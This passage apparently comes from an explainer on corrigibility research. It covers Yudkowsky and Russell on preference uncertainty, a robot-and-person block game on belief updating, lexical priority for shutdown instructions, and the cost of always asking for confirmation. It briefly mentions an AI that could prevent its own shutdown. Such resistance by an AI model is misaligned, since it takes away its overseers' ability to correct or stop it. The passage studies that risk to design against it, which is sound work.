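Yudkowsky and Russell disagree mainly about how wrong the final model would be. Simpler systems give Yudkowsky some support, because a program that assumes a linear utility can become certain of its weights even when no weights fit the user. But small errors in such a model often leave the decision unchanged, which supports Russell's last point. An error also does much less harm in a travel assistant, whose user can cancel the booking or close the app, than in an AI that could prevent its own shutdown.

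*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different objection, that the assistant is uncertain only about which utility function the user has, not about whether they have one. Someone who forms a preference only when asked, as in Slovic's research, could reject a plan without having a stable utility function for the rejection to reveal.

Corrections can also come too late for a robot whose model includes the true goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At the crucial step, one shape requires the person to put a block at the side, while the other allows a block at the side or on top. A standard robot assumes that people who want the second shape pick either position equally often, so a block at the side is twice as likely if they want the first. If b is the robot's prior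 probability that they want the first shape, its posterior is

2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. If the robot starts with a probability of more than two-thirds on the second shape, a person who wants the first can't make any move that stops the robot from finishing the second. An overconfident prior causes the same problem in a travel survey, but here the person has time to give only one answer.

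Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to have the robot treat each move as deliberate teaching. If a person puts a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have avoided confusion by putting the block on top. The robot can then follow one clear signal, whatever it believed at first. The method works in a class of games where each goal has its own distinguishing action. Other researchers worry that it relies too heavily on people intending to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to people's actions even if that assumption is inaccurate.

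Some researchers would make obedience independent of what the system has learned about preferences. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the system first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. With an ordinary utility function, a bonus of 100 for obeying fails if finishing the task seems worth 150 more than stopping. A larger bonus only raises the threshold for disobeying, while lexical priority removes it. They acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from data, since whether the user wants a shutdown depends on the instruction they have just given. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a similar proposal by Nayebi that doesn't need the system to be uncertain about preferences.

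A shopping assistant could apply the same principle by always asking for confirmation before it spends money, however sure it is of the user's tastes, though some of these questions would be unnecessary. In the hotel example, if users err 5% of the time, asking every time lowers expected utility by about 0.3 when the assistant is 99% confident and that confidence is accurate. If the assistant is 99% confident but should be only 80% confident, asking every time raises expected utility by 3.4.
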